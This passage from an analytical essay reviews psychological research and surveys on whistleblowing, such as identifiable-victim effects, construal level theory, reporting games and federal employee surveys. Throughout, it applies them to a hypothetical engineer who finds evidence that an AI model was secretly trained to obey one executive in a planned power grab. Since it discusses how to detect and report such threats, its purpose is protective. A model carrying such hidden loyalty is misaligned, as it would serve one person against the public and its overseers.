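Seubert's results also bear on whether people help victims and report culprits for the same reasons. A photograph of the victim made participants spend more on compensation, but only a photograph of the offender increased punishment. If sympathy likewise leads insiders to help the victim, the laboratory worker might phone her patient's doctor and correct the result without ever mentioning the managers who ignored the faulty machine. The engineer has no such alternative, since he can't compensate a population for a coup that hasn't happened. The experiments are small, though, and participants could choose between compensation and punishment, whereas an insider may need to report the culprit to protect the victim.

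A named victim can even weaken an accusation. According to Conry-Murray, participants in the harassment research judged victims more negatively when the victims were identified, especially if they were women. A report about a power grab has a small advantage here, because nobody can question the character or motives of victims who don't exist yet. Critics could question the engineer's motives instead.

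Overall, these experiments give little reason to expect a nameable culprit to make up for the lack of an identifiable victim. Most of the studies of bystanders suggest the opposite, and the study that found more punishment involved people whom the culprit had personally cheated. Their sense of being wronged might carry over to insiders. An engineer who thinks "he lied to me about what I was building" has a personal grievance that does not depend on any future victim. None of the experiments tested that kind of betrayal, so it is only a guess that it would produce the same anger.

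"Unidentified" also means something different in the experiments than it does at a company. In the laboratory, the culprit is certainly guilty and only his identity is unknown. At the AI company, the engineer can tell from the log whom the model obeys, but that person may not have trained it to do so. An ambitious subordinate could have done it to please him, or a rival to discredit him. If forty people could have started the training run from a shared account, any of them could be responsible. Accusing the wrong one would be a serious injustice, and that risk might keep the engineer quiet longer than any lack of anger.

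If bystanders tend to be lenient towards people they can identify, it would help to settle the rules before there is a suspect. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues observe that legislators write rules for people they can't identify, while judges deal with particular individuals, so the two may treat similar facts differently. A company's staff could agree in advance that any undisclosed loyalty in a model must be reported to the board. The engineer would then only have to decide whether the log shows such a loyalty, not whether a man he knows deserves to be punished.

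### Harm that is far off or unlikely

The coup would also be years away, if it came at all. The best-known psychological account of how people think about such remote events is construal level theory, developed mainly by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. It holds that people think more abstractly about events that are far away in time or space or unlikely to happen, and about people who are different from themselves. For example, someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before the wedding thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

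Psychologists usually measure how abstractly people think by giving them a list of everyday actions and asking them to choose a concrete or an abstract description of each. "Locking a door", for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 such actions to 32 people, who imagined doing them either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by almost a whole standard deviation (d = 0.92).

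In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated this test and ran three others in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The table gives their results. A positive number means people thought more abstractly about the distant case, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
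|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | Living in a new flat nearby or in a distant city | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social | Someone similar or dissimilar acting | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

The effect of time was about an eleventh the size of the original. People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for tomorrow. A random person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% implied by the original result. The reversed effect of social distance disappeared once the researchers allowed for how flattering the descriptions sounded. The abstract ones sounded more flattering, which made people choose them for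 someone like themselves.

Defenders of the theory dispute this verdict in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026), which objects that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the descriptions of distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a new study that found an effect of time. Some of these objections have partial answers. When Calderon and colleagues removed the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, though it was no longer statistically significant. They also found no sign that results varied by country or language. Their measure was sensitive enough to detect a large difference when people were explicitly told to think abstractly or concretely.

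*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project, describes attempts to replicate 20 published studies sampled from the literature, with 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, which makes it harder to blame the failures on one set of materials. Distance in time may still have a small effect on how abstractly people think, but the effect is too small to explain why an insider would ignore a coup.

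Abstract thinking wouldn't necessarily discourage the engineer. Described concretely, what happened sounds innocent, since somebody just added several thousand examples to a data set. He sees what is wrong only when he asks what the examples are for, and the answer ("giving one man control of the model") is abstract. A principle such as "nobody may secretly take over a government" is abstract too. If distance did make people think about purposes instead of details, it could make a planned coup look worse.

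The theory's failure also does not show that people care about distant harm as much as present harm. Calderon and colleagues measured how people described actions and did not ask whether anyone had done wrong. People might neglect the future for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

Markowitz and Shariff argued in a 2012 article that climate change fails to trigger people's moral intuitions partly because it is complex and its victims seem far away in time and place, and partly because its uncertainty encourages wishful thinking. Those features also apply to a power grab. But they added that nobody intends to change the climate, and that people resist feeling guilty about their own contribution. Billions of people share the blame for climate change by driving cars and heating their homes, whereas a coup needs someone who intends it, and an engineer who had nothing to do with the training has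 no guilt of his own to resist. Climate change is therefore comparable to a power grab in its victims but not in its perpetrators. Markowitz and Shariff also drew on earlier psychology to explain public indifference, and did not test whether any of these features would stop an employee from reporting.

### Caring less and believing less

An engineer who says nothing about a distant harm may be discounting it, believing it will happen but giving it less weight because it is years away. Or he may doubt that it will happen at all. These two attitudes differ greatly in how much they reduce the reason to speak.

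In the earlier illustration, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a coup subjugates 300 million people amounts to 30,000 expected victims. If the coup would come in five years and the engineer gives harm 10% less weight for each year of delay, the 30,000 count as about 17,700. Even if he is so impatient that he halves the weight every year, they count as about 940. But if he gives future harm full weight and puts the chance at one in a million, only 300 expected victims remain. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of an unprecedented event. Over a few years, then, doubt about whether the coup will happen can do far more than impatience to make the harm seem negligible.

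The distinction also affects what would change the engineer's mind. If he doubts the danger, a second log, or a test in which the model puts the executive's wishes above the law, might make him take it seriously within an afternoon. Such evidence would do nothing for someone who already expected the coup but regarded it as a problem for later, though he might respond to learning that the plan was due next month.

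Delay and doubt are hard to separate in practice because there is more time for something to prevent a distant harm. The board might dismiss the executive, or a rival's model might make his useless. An experiment could separate them by telling every participant that a harm was 50% likely and varying only the date, then fixing the date and varying only the probability. Calderon and colleagues varied time and likelihood in separate experiments, but they measured abstraction. A similar experiment that asked whether participants would report a colleague would be much more informative about whistleblowing.

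It would also need to allow for another reason to wait. An engineer could believe in the danger and care about it fully, yet think he can report it next month, when he knows more. The laboratory worker doesn't have this reason, because the doctor will have changed the dose by then. All of this concerns doubt about the future harm. Surveys of real workplaces address the separate question of whether employees have enough proof of the wrongdoing itself.

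### Judges who have nothing to lose

Almost everyone in these experiments was a bystander judging a stranger. Some of the games charged participants to punish the culprit, but participants chose how much to spend, and the culprit couldn't dismiss them, sue them or turn their friends against them. Many of the other studies asked only what people thought an offender deserved, and participants risked nothing by recommending a heavy sentence for a fictional pickpocket.

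The researchers also gave players the facts, so no one had to work out whether the other person had really kept the money or persuade a sceptical official of it. An insider might be just as angry as the players in Small and Loewenstein's game and still say nothing, because he isn't sure he is right or doesn't know who would listen.

Participants could also choose the punishment and stop when they thought it was enough. The engineer loses that control once he gives the log to a regulator or a journalist, because other people then decide what happens to the executive and everyone else at the company. He might think the executive should lose his job but still keep the log to himself because he fears that three hundred colleagues would lose theirs too.

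## Laboratory experiments on reporting a manager

Some researchers have built miniature companies in the laboratory, where participants can pay to report a boss. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, recruited 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and made 206 of them employees who could pay to have a law-breaking manager fined. They also varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime was hurting it.

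### How the game worked

In each session, six participants played members of the public and the others formed firms of three. The firms began with team-building, in which members guessed whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted various pictures and then did arithmetic. Everyone in a firm earned money whenever any member answered correctly. This seems to have made the firms slightly more cohesive, since their members did a little better than members of the public in a separate game that rewards a group only if everyone makes an effort.

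The experimenters then picked one person in each firm at random to be the manager, and the main game went as follows:

1. Each employee solved up to 12 addition problems. Every correct answer earned her two units of money and added one unit to the firm's shared fund. Two units were worth a dollar.
2. The manager had a fixed wage of 24 units. He could double the fund honestly by solving at least eight of 12 harder multiplication problems, or he could enlarge it by "breaking the law", which took two units from each of the six members of the public.
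3. The manager received half of the fund and each employee a quarter, so the employees profited from the crime.
4. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee decided whether to blow the whistle if he had broken the law. Reporting would cost her five units and cost him 14.
5. The experimenters chose one of the two employees at random and carried out her decision.

The members of the public got none of their money back. Butler and colleagues chose this rule because real victims of corporate crime rarely receive full compensation, but it also meant an employee could punish the manager without protecting anyone. Sympathy for the victims was therefore unlikely to affect her decision. The engineer with the training log, by contrast, would be reporting largely to prevent the harm.

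Some employees could earn a reward of 10 units for reporting, which turned a loss of five into a gain of five. Some also knew that members of the public could send each whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The harm was labelled "visible" or "invisible" according to what the public knew about it. When it was visible, the public knew that every law-breaking manager cost each of them two units. When it was invisible, they knew that managers could break the law but not that they lost money by it.

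In both versions, the employees knew about the losses, and the victims were six strangers in the same session who each lost the same small sum on the same day. The experiment therefore tests whether employees act differently when the victims know that they are victims. It does not test whether employees do more for an identifiable victim or care less about prospective harm.

That difference still matters for a power grab, because the public doesn't know that a company has trained a model to obey one executive. The comparison is inexact, though, because in the invisible version the public remained ignorant of its losses even after someone blew the whistle, whereas the engineer's disclosure would tell people what was being planned. The harm would stay invisible only if they heard about the training log and couldn't see why it mattered.

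### Who paid to report

About a third of the employees chose to report, but the rate varied widely between versions. The table gives the percentages, with the numbers of employees worked out from the size of each session.

| What employees could expect | Harm invisible to the public | Harm visible to the public |
|---|---|---|
| No reward and no faces | 19% (5 of 26) | 23% (5 of 22) |
| Faces only | 9% (2 of 22) | 18% (5 of 28) |
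| Reward only | 59% (20 of 34) | 21% (5 of 24) |
| Reward and faces | 40% (8 of 20) | 57% (17 of 30) |

The first row is the simplest comparison, and the difference it shows is so small that one more whistleblower among the 26 would have erased it. But the groups are also small, and the figures are compatible with visible harm changing the whistleblowing rate by anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 27, so they can't show that visibility makes no difference. Across both groups, 10 of 48 employees were willing to pay to punish a manager when they expected no reward or approval and could not help the victims.

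Butler and colleagues also pooled all 206 decisions in a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Employees who expected the public to judge them were 16 percentage points less likely to report when the harm was invisible and 16 points more likely when it was visible. The decrease was statistically significant, but the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

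The rise also depended on money. When Butler and colleagues estimated the effect of public judgement separately with and without a reward, it changed reporting of visible harm by +37 points with a reward and −3 points without one. An engineer who expects no payment therefore can't count on public judgement to encourage him, even if the public fully understands the danger. His position is closest to that of the employees who were offered no reward and were judged by a public unaware of the harm. Only two of those 22 employees reported, which fits the pessimistic argument, but the group is far too small to settle it.

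Without faces, the reward roughly tripled reporting of invisible harm but had no effect on reporting of visible harm. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may undermine a moral motive that is stronger when the public knows it is being hurt. They call this explanation speculative, and they did not design the experiment to test it.

### What the public thought of whistleblowers

Members of the public approved of whistleblowers less often when they knew they were losing money, although employees apparently expected the opposite. Without rewards, 13 of 18 members of the public sent smiling faces to whistleblowers when the harm was invisible, and seven of 18 did when it was visible. With rewards, 14 of 18 did when the harm was invisible and 15 of 24 when it was visible. Butler and colleagues suspect that people who knew about their losses blamed everyone in the firm, including the whistleblower,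 or used the faces to show they were unhappy with the result.

Hardly anyone frowned in any version, so employees who stayed silent for fear of disapproval were worrying about something that rarely happened. The engineer might be making the same mistake, although the reactions of students who have lost a dollar are weak evidence of how a hostile newspaper or former colleagues would respond.

The visibility of a real harm is also hard to judge. Butler and colleagues asked participants about four actual whistleblowers, including Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the American government. Early in their paper, they suggest that opinion about him is divided because the harm he exposed was "more diffuse, distant and difficult to quantify" than the harm of the Vietnam War. Later they list his case among those with clearly visible social costs, citing national security. They seem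 to have had a different harm in mind each time. People could disagree in the same way about a secret loyalty, since one reader of the log might see a dubious data set and another the end of free elections.

### Money, morals and approval

Butler and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model in which an employee weighs money, her own morals and other people's opinion. In plain notation, she reports if

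x + 2m(2p − 1) + 2s(2q − 1) > 0

Here x is the money she gains by reporting, which is negative if she loses money. She believes there is a probability p that reporting is the right thing to do and a probability q that other people will approve. The weights m and s measure how much she cares about doing right and about approval, in the same units as x.

The term 2p − 1 comes from counting the right action as +1 and the wrong one as −1. It equals 1 if she is certain reporting is right, −1 if she is certain it is wrong, and 0 if she has no idea. The 2 in front is there because silence is a moral choice too. If reporting is right, she gains m by speaking and loses m by keeping quiet, a difference of 2m. Approval works in the same way. If nobody can judge her, q is one half in the model, so the last term is zero.

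Suppose that reporting costs five units, so x = −5, and that m = 4 and s = 2. An employee with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 gets −5 + 6.4 + 2.4 = 3.8, so she reports. If p falls to 0.7 and q to 0.5, the sum is −5 + 3.2 + 0 = −1.8, and she stays silent. She still thinks reporting is probably right, but not confidently enough to justify the cost.

Abstract harm could lower p because the evidence is harder to interpret. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the log shows a secret loyalty and a 40% chance that it shows a harmless experiment. If he is 95% sure that reporting a real loyalty would be right, but only 10% sure that reporting an experiment would be, his overall p is 0.61. With the same weights and no expected approval or disapproval, his sum is −3.24. The laboratory worker, who knows that the blood result is false, might have a p of 0.95, which makes her sum 2.2. She reports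 and he doesn't, even though they care equally about doing right and neither was moved by the thought of a particular victim.

The engineer would change his decision only if p were above about 0.81, which means he would have to be about 84% sure that the loyalty is real. Better evidence would therefore influence him more in this example than a photograph of a future victim.

Abstract harm could also lower q. The public may not understand why an obedient model is dangerous, and may see someone who accuses an employer over an event that hasn't happened as disloyal or a crank. If q fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the approval term would drop from 2.4 to −0.8. This drop could silence an employee whose decision was close, but not one who was confident and cared much more about her conscience than about other people's opinions.

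The model has no term for the size of the harm. Butler and colleagues assume that people's weights are the same in every version of the game, which is reasonable when each victim always loses a dollar. But someone might care more about doing right when a whole country is at stake. If that doubled m from 4 to 8, an employee with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 would get 1.4 and report after all. Losing a job, though, costs much more than $2.50. With x = −50 and the original weights, even complete certainty about both morality and approval would leave the sum at −38. The prediction for a power grab therefore depends on whether the weight on morality grows as fast as the loss from reporting, which can't be learned from a game with such small stakes.

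The model also doesn't predict how visibility should affect p. Butler and colleagues offer two versions to explain the puzzling result with rewards. In one, visible harm makes reporting seem less moral because it feels more like siding with the public against the firm. In the other, visible harm makes reporting seem more moral, and a reward then spoils that effect. Either version can fit the result after the fact. The model is useful for working out why someone might stay silent, but it doesn't show that abstract harm will keep people silent.

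### The missing comparison

A direct test of the pessimistic argument could use almost the same game. The manager's crime would take 12 units from one member of the public, and the experimenters would draw that person's number either before or after the employee decided whether to report, as Small and Loewenstein did with donors. In another version, the victim would lose the money either today or in a month. Reporting would also have to save the victim's money, so that a wish to protect someone could affect the result.

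Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Butler and colleagues'. If 20% of employees reported in one version and 25% in the other, the experimenters would need roughly 1,100 employees in each version to have the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied either the victim or the timing of the harm in this way. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses a whistleblowing story about a doctor who bills an insurer for treatment that never took place, but it varies whether a colleague tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The new respondents are also language models playing people, so their answers couldn't establish what a human employee would do.

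An older experiment at least shows that some people will give up money to report a harm whose victims they can't identify. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), in *Business Ethics in Organizations*, put students into 111 pairs of one manager and one employee, who earned money together by counting sevens in grids of numbers. After five rounds, the managers also began to receive money meant for a real charity, which they could divert to the firm. The manager diverted money in 88 pairs, and 33 of the employees in those pairs reported it, although reporting cost them money and ended the partnership.

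In the experiment by Bartuli and colleagues, 37.5% of the employees who could report did so, even though the people the charity would have helped were statistical victims. This makes it hard to argue that insiders act only when there is an identifiable victim. More employees might have reported if the money had been for one particular child, but the experiment did not test this. The reporting rate is not directly comparable with the results from Santa Barbara, because employees in this experiment had repeated opportunities to report.

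### Loyalty to the people nearby

An employee's view of what is right may depend on whether she puts fairness or loyalty first. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested this in five online studies. In the first, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to stabbing a shopkeeper to death. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report (r = .28).

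This was only a correlation, so Waytz and colleagues next tried to change people's priorities. They asked 142 people to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, those who defended justice then rated their willingness to report at 4.98 on average, compared with 4.47 for those who defended loyalty. In a repeat with 151 people, the gap was smaller, at 4.67 against 4.30. The essay task may have given participants some idea of which answer the researchers wanted, although in the repeat Waytz and colleagues presented the essays and the questions as separate studies, and almost nobody saw a connection.

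In both studies, the essays mattered mainly when the offender was close to the participant. In the first, people who had defended justice scored 4.44 for reporting a relative, and those who had defended loyalty scored 3.56. For reporting a stranger, the scores were 5.48 and 5.37. At a large AI company, an engineer might barely know the executive and so would feel little personal loyalty to him. The engineer's loyalty to colleagues at nearby desks would be harder to overcome.

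The seven offences also differ in whether they have a particular victim. In the study with 142 people, participants were most willing to report the stabbing and the robbery of a woman, which both have a particular victim. But these are also the most serious crimes on the list, so seriousness alone could explain the ranking. Embezzling $1,000 from a workplace came third, with average scores of 5.61 after the justice essays and 5.02 after the loyalty essays. So people were fairly willing to report a crime against an organisation, even when they had just argued for loyalty.

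Waytz and colleagues then asked 135 people to recall a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported said that fairness had driven them more than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72 on a ten-point scale). Those who had kept quiet said that loyalty had driven them more than fairness (7.55 against 4.51). These were real choices, but people explained them afterwards. Loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear, so its importance may be exaggerated.

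Only the last of the five studies let people report someone during the study. In it, 157 online workers saw a sloppily done typing task, supposedly by another worker, and answered questions about whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. People who had just written about fairness among workers gave harsher answers than those who had written about loyalty (4.36 versus 3.72 out of seven). Fischer and Gollwitzer doubt that this counts as whistleblowing, since sloppy typing is hardly immoral and the questions come closer to measuring punishment.

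The game in Santa Barbara offers a little evidence from people who had some money at stake. Employees who had done worse than the rest of their firm in the team-building stage, and so owed more of their earnings to their team-mates, were less likely to report the manager. Butler and colleagues suggest that these employees may have felt indebted. If they are right, a few minutes of guessing painters may create some loyalty, and an engineer who owes years of salary and valuable shares to his company's success could feel it much more strongly.

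But loyalty can also favour disclosure. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as loyalty to a larger group, such as society. This might work unusually well for a power grab, because the engineer belongs to the public that the executive would rule. He could see silence as a betrayal of his country, whereas silence about a fraud against foreign investors is harder to see that way.

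Thinking about distant goals may help too. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), in *The psychology of whistleblowing*, cite two studies by Packer, Fujita and Herman in which people were more willing to criticise their own group after being led to think about criticism in an abstract, long-term way. If this effect is real, the remoteness of a coup could make the engineer more willing to challenge his colleagues. But the studies rely on the same theory of abstract thinking that did badly in large replications, so this is only a possibility.

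### What people predict and what they do

Most of this evidence on loyalty comes from asking people what they would do, and their answers can be badly wrong, as Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange showed in a 2012 experiment described in Fischer and Gollwitzer's review. An experimenter told 149 university students that a pilot study of sensory deprivation had caused panic and hallucinations. He asked them to recommend the study to fellow students as "exciting" and "incredible" without mentioning these effects. The room had a postbox where they could leave a note for the ethics committee.

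Only 14 students (9.4%) blew the whistle. When the researchers described the same situation to another 138 people, 64.5% said they would have reported it.

The harm in this experiment partly resembles the harm in the engineer's problem. Nobody had yet signed up for the dangerous study, so the victims were statistical and the harm prospective. But the harm being in the future can't explain the difference between 64.5% and 9.4%, because the people who made predictions were considering the same future victims. Their answers suggest that people can easily see why such a harm deserves reporting, but that something else stops them from reporting it when they face the choice themselves.

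Dungan and colleagues attribute the gap to psychological closeness. Reporting seems right and easy when people consider it in the abstract, but obedience and loyalty become much harder to resist when an authority is in front of them. For the engineer, the harm may be years away, but he might easily imagine the executive asking at Monday's meeting who copied the log.

People also like to give flattering answers when they risk nothing by doing so, and they may misunderstand their own motives. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey in which participants were poor at predicting how much loyalty and concern for others matter to reporting. An AI engineer could sincerely say that he would expose a coup and then not do it.

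Fischer and Gollwitzer think participants in economic games are less likely to give answers that flatter themselves, because reporting costs them money. In Santa Barbara, though, an employee who promised to report usually paid nothing. She paid only if the manager had broken the law and the experimenters picked both her decision over her colleague's and that stage, out of four, for payment. About 8% of managers broke the law, and a report took effect in three of 103 firms, so promising to report cost two or three cents on average, although employees couldn't know this in advance. Without a reward or faces, 21% of employees promised to report, but even that may be more than would have reported after watching a manager take the money.

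In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) later studied what might make resistance easier. They used nearly the same story with 600 students in Palermo, 100 in each of six versions, and recorded whether the students refused to write the misleading message. Refusing is less demanding than reporting because it doesn't require complaining to anyone else.

| Situation | Refused |
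|---|---|
| Student only read about the situation and predicted what they would do | 86% |
| Student faced the experimenter alone | 21% |
| Student heard that others had refused earlier | 26% |
| Student had just refused another person's unethical request | 42% |
| Student would also have to attend long meetings | 59% |
| Two other participants, secretly actors, refused in the same room | 76% |

The predictions were again far too optimistic, though Bocchiaro and Zimbardo warn that asking people what they would do may have hinted that something was wrong. Comparisons between students who actually faced the experimenter do not have this problem. Refusal rose by 55 percentage points when two people in the same room objected, while news of an earlier refusal made no significant difference. Some of these refusals had little to do with morality. One student called the research useful and reported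 refusing only to avoid the meetings.

None of these changes made the future victims easier to identify. If the changes affect reporting as they affect refusal, colleagues who object openly could matter far more to the engineer than knowing who would be hurt. Such support is unlikely with a secret loyalty, because only a few people would know about it and each might be reading the log alone.

An outsider could still make it easier to speak up by asking. In a 1991 experiment that Fischer and Gollwitzer also describe, Miceli, Dozier and Near had an experimenter ask 295 participants to give false answers that fitted his hypothesis. When a later questionnaire asked whether anyone had requested something objectionable, 31.5% said yes and described what had happened. The harm was diffuse, since faked data mislead whoever relies on the research. The rate was still more than three times that in the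 postbox experiment, perhaps because participants only had to answer a question. The experiments differed in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. An AI company's board could easily try this by having an outside auditor regularly ask every engineer whether anyone had told them to train a model to obey a particular person.

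## Surveys of employees who saw wrongdoing

An employee who reports her manager may have to work with him for years, a risk that students in an experiment don't face. Surveys of people who saw wrongdoing in their own workplace are therefore better evidence of what insiders do when they have something to lose. They also record what kinds of harm people reported. In one of the largest, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal civil servants from unfair treatment, sent a questionnaire to 71,970 of them in 2010 and received 42,020 replies.

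*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used the replies to compare employees who had reported wrongdoing with those who had kept quiet. The Board had asked everyone whether, in the past year, they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Of the 3,770 who said yes, 1,764 had told someone able to act, such as a supervisor, a member of Congress or their agency's inspector general (its in-house investigator), and 1,312 had not reported it. The comparison left out 93 people who didn't say whether they had reported it and 601 who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or some unspecified person.

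Of the respondents included in the analysis, 57% had reported the wrongdoing they saw. Counting the 601 excluded respondents as non-reporters would lower the rate to 48%, still about five times the 9.4% in the postbox experiment. Memory may explain part of the difference, since people who reported wrongdoing are less likely to forget it. Federal employees might also have had months to decide, and could often report by telling their boss.

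### What the employees had seen

The Board asked each observer to classify the most serious problem they had seen. The table gives the shares that Dungan and colleagues report. The last column, on who bears the harm, is a rough judgement and does not come from the survey.

| Type of wrongdoing | Share of observers | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Waste, such as a badly managed programme or payments to ineligible people | 60% | Taxpayers in general |
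| Unfairness, such as bribery, abuse of position or favouring a contractor | 14% | The public, sometimes a particular rival |
| Danger to public health or safety | 4% | People at risk, often not yet known |
| Theft of federal money or property | 4% | Taxpayers in general |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 18% | Varies |

Most of these employees had seen a diffuse harm. Observers estimated the cost at more than $100,000 in 35% of cases, but even a $100,000 loss works out to about a thirtieth of a cent per American.

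Many of the employees who saw waste still reported it. Overall, 57% of observers reported what they saw, but only 40% had seen danger, unfairness, theft or some other violation. Even if everyone in that 40% spoke up, at least 29% of those who saw waste must have reported it too, assuming that the people Dungan and colleagues left out had seen much the same mix of wrongs. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because some observers of the other wrongs surely kept quiet. Reports of danger to health or safety could make up at most 7% of all reports.

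So insiders do not need an identifiable victim before they report. They might still report more often when there is one, as the pessimistic argument about power grabs predicts. Wasted money is also a harm that has already happened or is happening now, so these reports are better evidence about diffuse harm than about future harm.

### Concern for the public and doubts about proof

Dungan and colleagues grouped 147 of the Board's questions by which ones people tended to answer alike. They used the resulting 14 factors together to predict whether an observer had reported. The table shows some of the results, and its last column converts each one into a reporting rate, starting from the average of 57%.

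| If an employee scored one point higher on | Odds of reporting multiplied by | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 1.32 | 64% |
| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | 1.16 | 61% |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 57% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection | 0.85 | 53% |
| Doubts about seriousness or proof | 0.83 | 53% |

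All of these except fear of reprisal were statistically significant. Concern for others had the largest effect, which remained significant when Dungan and colleagues controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. With those controls, the effect of loyalty became marginal.

None of the five statements used to measure "concern for others" mentions a victim. One reads "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Two are about the importance of serving the public, and another is about standing up for "the rights of others" despite ridicule. The last is about making sacrifices "for the good of the agency", which could just as well express loyalty. The best predictor of reporting was therefore something close to public spirit. An engineer could have plenty of it without being able to picture anyone who would suffer under the executive.

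But the employees answered all these questions after they had reported or kept quiet. Someone who had taken a risk by reporting might afterwards describe herself as the kind of person who stands up for others. Dungan and colleagues tried to address this in a second study, in which 150 American workers rated themselves on one statement for each factor before they knew the study concerned whistleblowing. They then said how likely they would be to report a colleague, a boss or a contractor. Workers who were more concerned for others were again more willing to report, those who were more loyal were less willing, and no other factor made a significant difference. Asking the questions in this order removes the worry that people were justifying a past choice, but the study returns to asking people what they would do.

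The big survey included similar hypothetical questions. Observers' doubts about seriousness or proof had no relation to what they said they would do. But when Dungan and colleagues looked at what the same group had done, those with doubts were more likely to have stayed silent. People can easily leave doubt out of an imagined case, because they are told that somebody did wrong. An AI engineer who promises to expose a coup is probably imagining one he is sure about.

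Fear of reprisal followed the opposite pattern, predicting lower willingness to report in hypothetical cases but not silence in real ones. Fear may still stop some people from reporting. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), which covers the same survey, reports that about 36% of those whose employers identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. If reporting made some people afraid, whistleblowers would score as high on fear as those whom fear had silenced, and the survey would not show fear's effect.

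The Board also asked all its respondents what would affect their decision to report something they saw tomorrow. Having too little proof would matter to 74%, at least to some extent. Worry that the event might not be serious enough would matter to 58%, and the same share would worry that it might not count as wrongdoing at all. A belief that nobody would do anything about it would influence 54%. Retaliation and career damage ranked lower.

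The engineer with the training log would have all of the most common worries at once. If he scored two points higher on the four-point scale of doubts than an otherwise average observer, his chance of reporting would fall from 57% to 48%, which is a noticeable drop but not a reason to expect silence. However, the scale measures how much doubt would generally weigh with a person, and nobody asked employees how good the evidence was in the cases they had seen. An unexplained data set may be far weaker evidence than most of them had.

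In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Employees who saw wrongdoing were more likely to have blown the whistle when their evidence was convincing and when the wrongdoing was serious. A power grab is about as serious as wrongdoing can be, but the evidence for it could be poor until very late.

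### Loyalty to a team

Loyalty did not always keep employees quiet. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, reanalyzed the 2010 survey and separated wrongdoing in the observer's own workgroup from wrongdoing elsewhere in the government. They measured how close-knit each group was by whether the observer agreed that it had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork.

In the least close-knit groups, 61% of observers reported a wrongdoer from their own group, compared with 48% in the most close-knit. Reporting of wrongdoers outside the group rose from 42% in the least close-knit groups to 59% in the most close-knit. Bergemann and Aven suggest that people in close-knit groups expect the group's support if someone retaliates. They found the same pattern among 294 online workers who imagined seeing a man put expensive product samples in his bag, so it doesn't depend entirely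 on people's memories of what they did.

An executive is rarely on an engineer's immediate team. If the engineer works in a close-knit alignment group and the executive's helpers work elsewhere, his friendships at work could make him more likely to report. The effect would be different for a colleague in post-training who knows that the person at the next desk added the secret step.

### Do employees report danger more often than waste?

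When the Board asked employees what would encourage them to report wrongdoing, 97% said it was important that the activity might endanger lives, and 92% said it was important that it might have a serious cost to the government. Both figures are so close to 100% that they barely indicate which consideration matters more to employees. They also don't measure what employees do when they come across a real danger.

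Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004), in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, compared actual reporting of different types of wrongdoing by employees of a large military base. Those who had seen sexual harassment, mismanagement or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report than those who had seen stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination. The table sorts these wrongs by whether they usually have a particular victim, which is again a rough judgement.

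| Victim | More often reported | Less often reported |
|---|---|---|
| Usually a particular person | Sexual harassment | Discrimination |
| Usually no particular person | Mismanagement | Waste, stealing |
| Could be either | Unspecified legal violations | Safety problems |

If employees reported mainly for the sake of people they could identify, harassment and discrimination would both be in the first column and mismanagement would not. Safety problems are in the same column as waste, so there is no sign here that danger to people prompts more reports than lost money does. Even the result for harassment is ambiguous, because the person reporting it is often the victim and may be protecting herself.

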